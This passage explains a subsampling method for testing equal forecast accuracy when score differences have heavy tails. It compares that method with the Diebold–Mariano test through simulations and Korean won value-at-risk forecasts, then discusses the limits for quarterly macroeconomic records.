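Frederiksen and colleagues replace the normal critical values with ones computed from the record. Their statistic is the sum of the score differences divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. They compute it for the full record and for every block of b consecutive observations, where b is 1.5√n, rounded down. The 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the block statistics are the critical values. If the forecasts are equally good, the statistic has approximately the same distribution in a long block as in the full record. If one is better, the full-record statistic grows faster than the block statistics and eventually passes a critical value. The method doesn't require estimating κ or the long-run variance.

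The simulations compare equally good forecasts. The differences between their scores depend on their own past values, with a coefficient of 0.5, and 90 percent of the extreme shocks to these differences fall on one side. The table shows how often nominal 5 percent tests rejected the true hypothesis of equal accuracy in 10,000 simulated records.

| Tail index κ | Diebold–Mariano, n = 1,000 | Diebold–Mariano, n = 100,000 | Subsampling, n = 1,000 | Subsampling, n = 100,000 |
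|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 71.2% | 70.6% | 50.4% | 15.1% |
| 1.3 | 35.2% | 33.0% | 15.3% | 6.0% |
| 1.5 | 18.0% | 16.3% | 8.3% | 4.9% |
| 1.7 | 11.1% | 8.1% | 6.1% | 4.3% |
| 1.9 | 8.0% | 6.0% | 4.6% | 4.0% |

The 70 percent error rate requires both very heavy tails and strong asymmetry. With symmetric shocks, the Diebold–Mariano test rejected in 3.0 to 7.6 percent of records for every tail index in the table. Subsampling improves with more data, but in the most extreme case it still rejects a true hypothesis three times as often as it should with 100,000 observations.

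### Risk forecasts for the Korean won

Frederiksen and colleagues applied both tests to 6,333 daily forecasts of the 5% quantile of won–dollar returns from 2000 to 2025. Of the ten methods, a GARCH model with parameters chosen to minimise a joint score for value-at-risk and expected shortfall had the best average score. By the Diebold–Mariano test, it was significantly better than all nine others, including three simple rolling windows that use the returns of the last 125, 250 or 500 days. With subsampling, the ranking by average score was the same, but the GARCH model's advantage over these three was no longer significant. Its advantage over most of the others remained significant.

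For the comparison with the 500-day window, the estimated tail index of the score differences was about 1.5. Of the largest 1 percent of differences in absolute size, 86 percent counted against the rolling window. Simulations with similar tails suggest that the Diebold–Mariano test rejects a true null hypothesis in about 16 to 18 percent of records, a serious error rate but far below 70 percent.

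Heavy tails do not fully explain why the result lost its significance. When the extremes mostly count against the rolling window, the theory implies that false rejections should usually favour the rolling window, because most records would contain too few of its worst days. The test here favoured the GARCH model, with a full-record statistic of 5.23 against a subsampling critical value of 6.29 on that side. The critical value may be so high partly because the rolling window adjusts slowly. A 500-day window can overstate or understate risk for months, so the score differences in a block of 119 days may nearly all have the same sign.

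The procedure may also contribute to the lack of significance. It does not subtract the full-record average from the blocks, so if the GARCH model is better, its advantage raises the block statistics too. By a rough calculation, this effect is about 1, close to the amount by which the statistic fell short. The lack of significance is therefore weak evidence that rolling windows are as good as the GARCH model.

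### From days to quarters

A longer record would give an evaluator of growth forecasts enough exceedances if the economy stayed the same, though collecting it could take decades. If the score differences had infinite variance, the normal critical values would be wrong however long the record. Infinite variance is also hard to diagnose in a short record. Frederiksen and colleagues judged the asymmetry of the tails from the 63 largest of their 6,333 score differences, while many quarterly records contain only about 60 observations in total. Subsampling does not help with 60 observations, because the blocks are 11 quarters long and only five fit without overlapping.

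Daily forecasts have other advantages over macroeconomic forecasts. One-day-ahead forecasts don't overlap, as four-quarter growth forecasts do, and market prices, unlike GDP figures, aren't revised later. Most importantly, two decades of daily returns include many separate bursts of volatility, while two decades of quarterly growth may include only two or three recessions. Coelho's one-year windows contain as many exceedances as a macroeconomic record, but those exceedances probably don't come from the same number of separate events.

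The choice of score can reduce the risk that score differences have infinite variance. If two forecasters' 10% quantiles for growth always stay within a few percentage points of each other, their QS(10%) differences have finite variance, even if growth has heavy tails. Log score differences between normal forecasts with different spreads can still have infinite variance, because they include squared errors. If growth had a tail index of 3, these differences would have a tail index of 1.5, the same as in the exchange-rate study.
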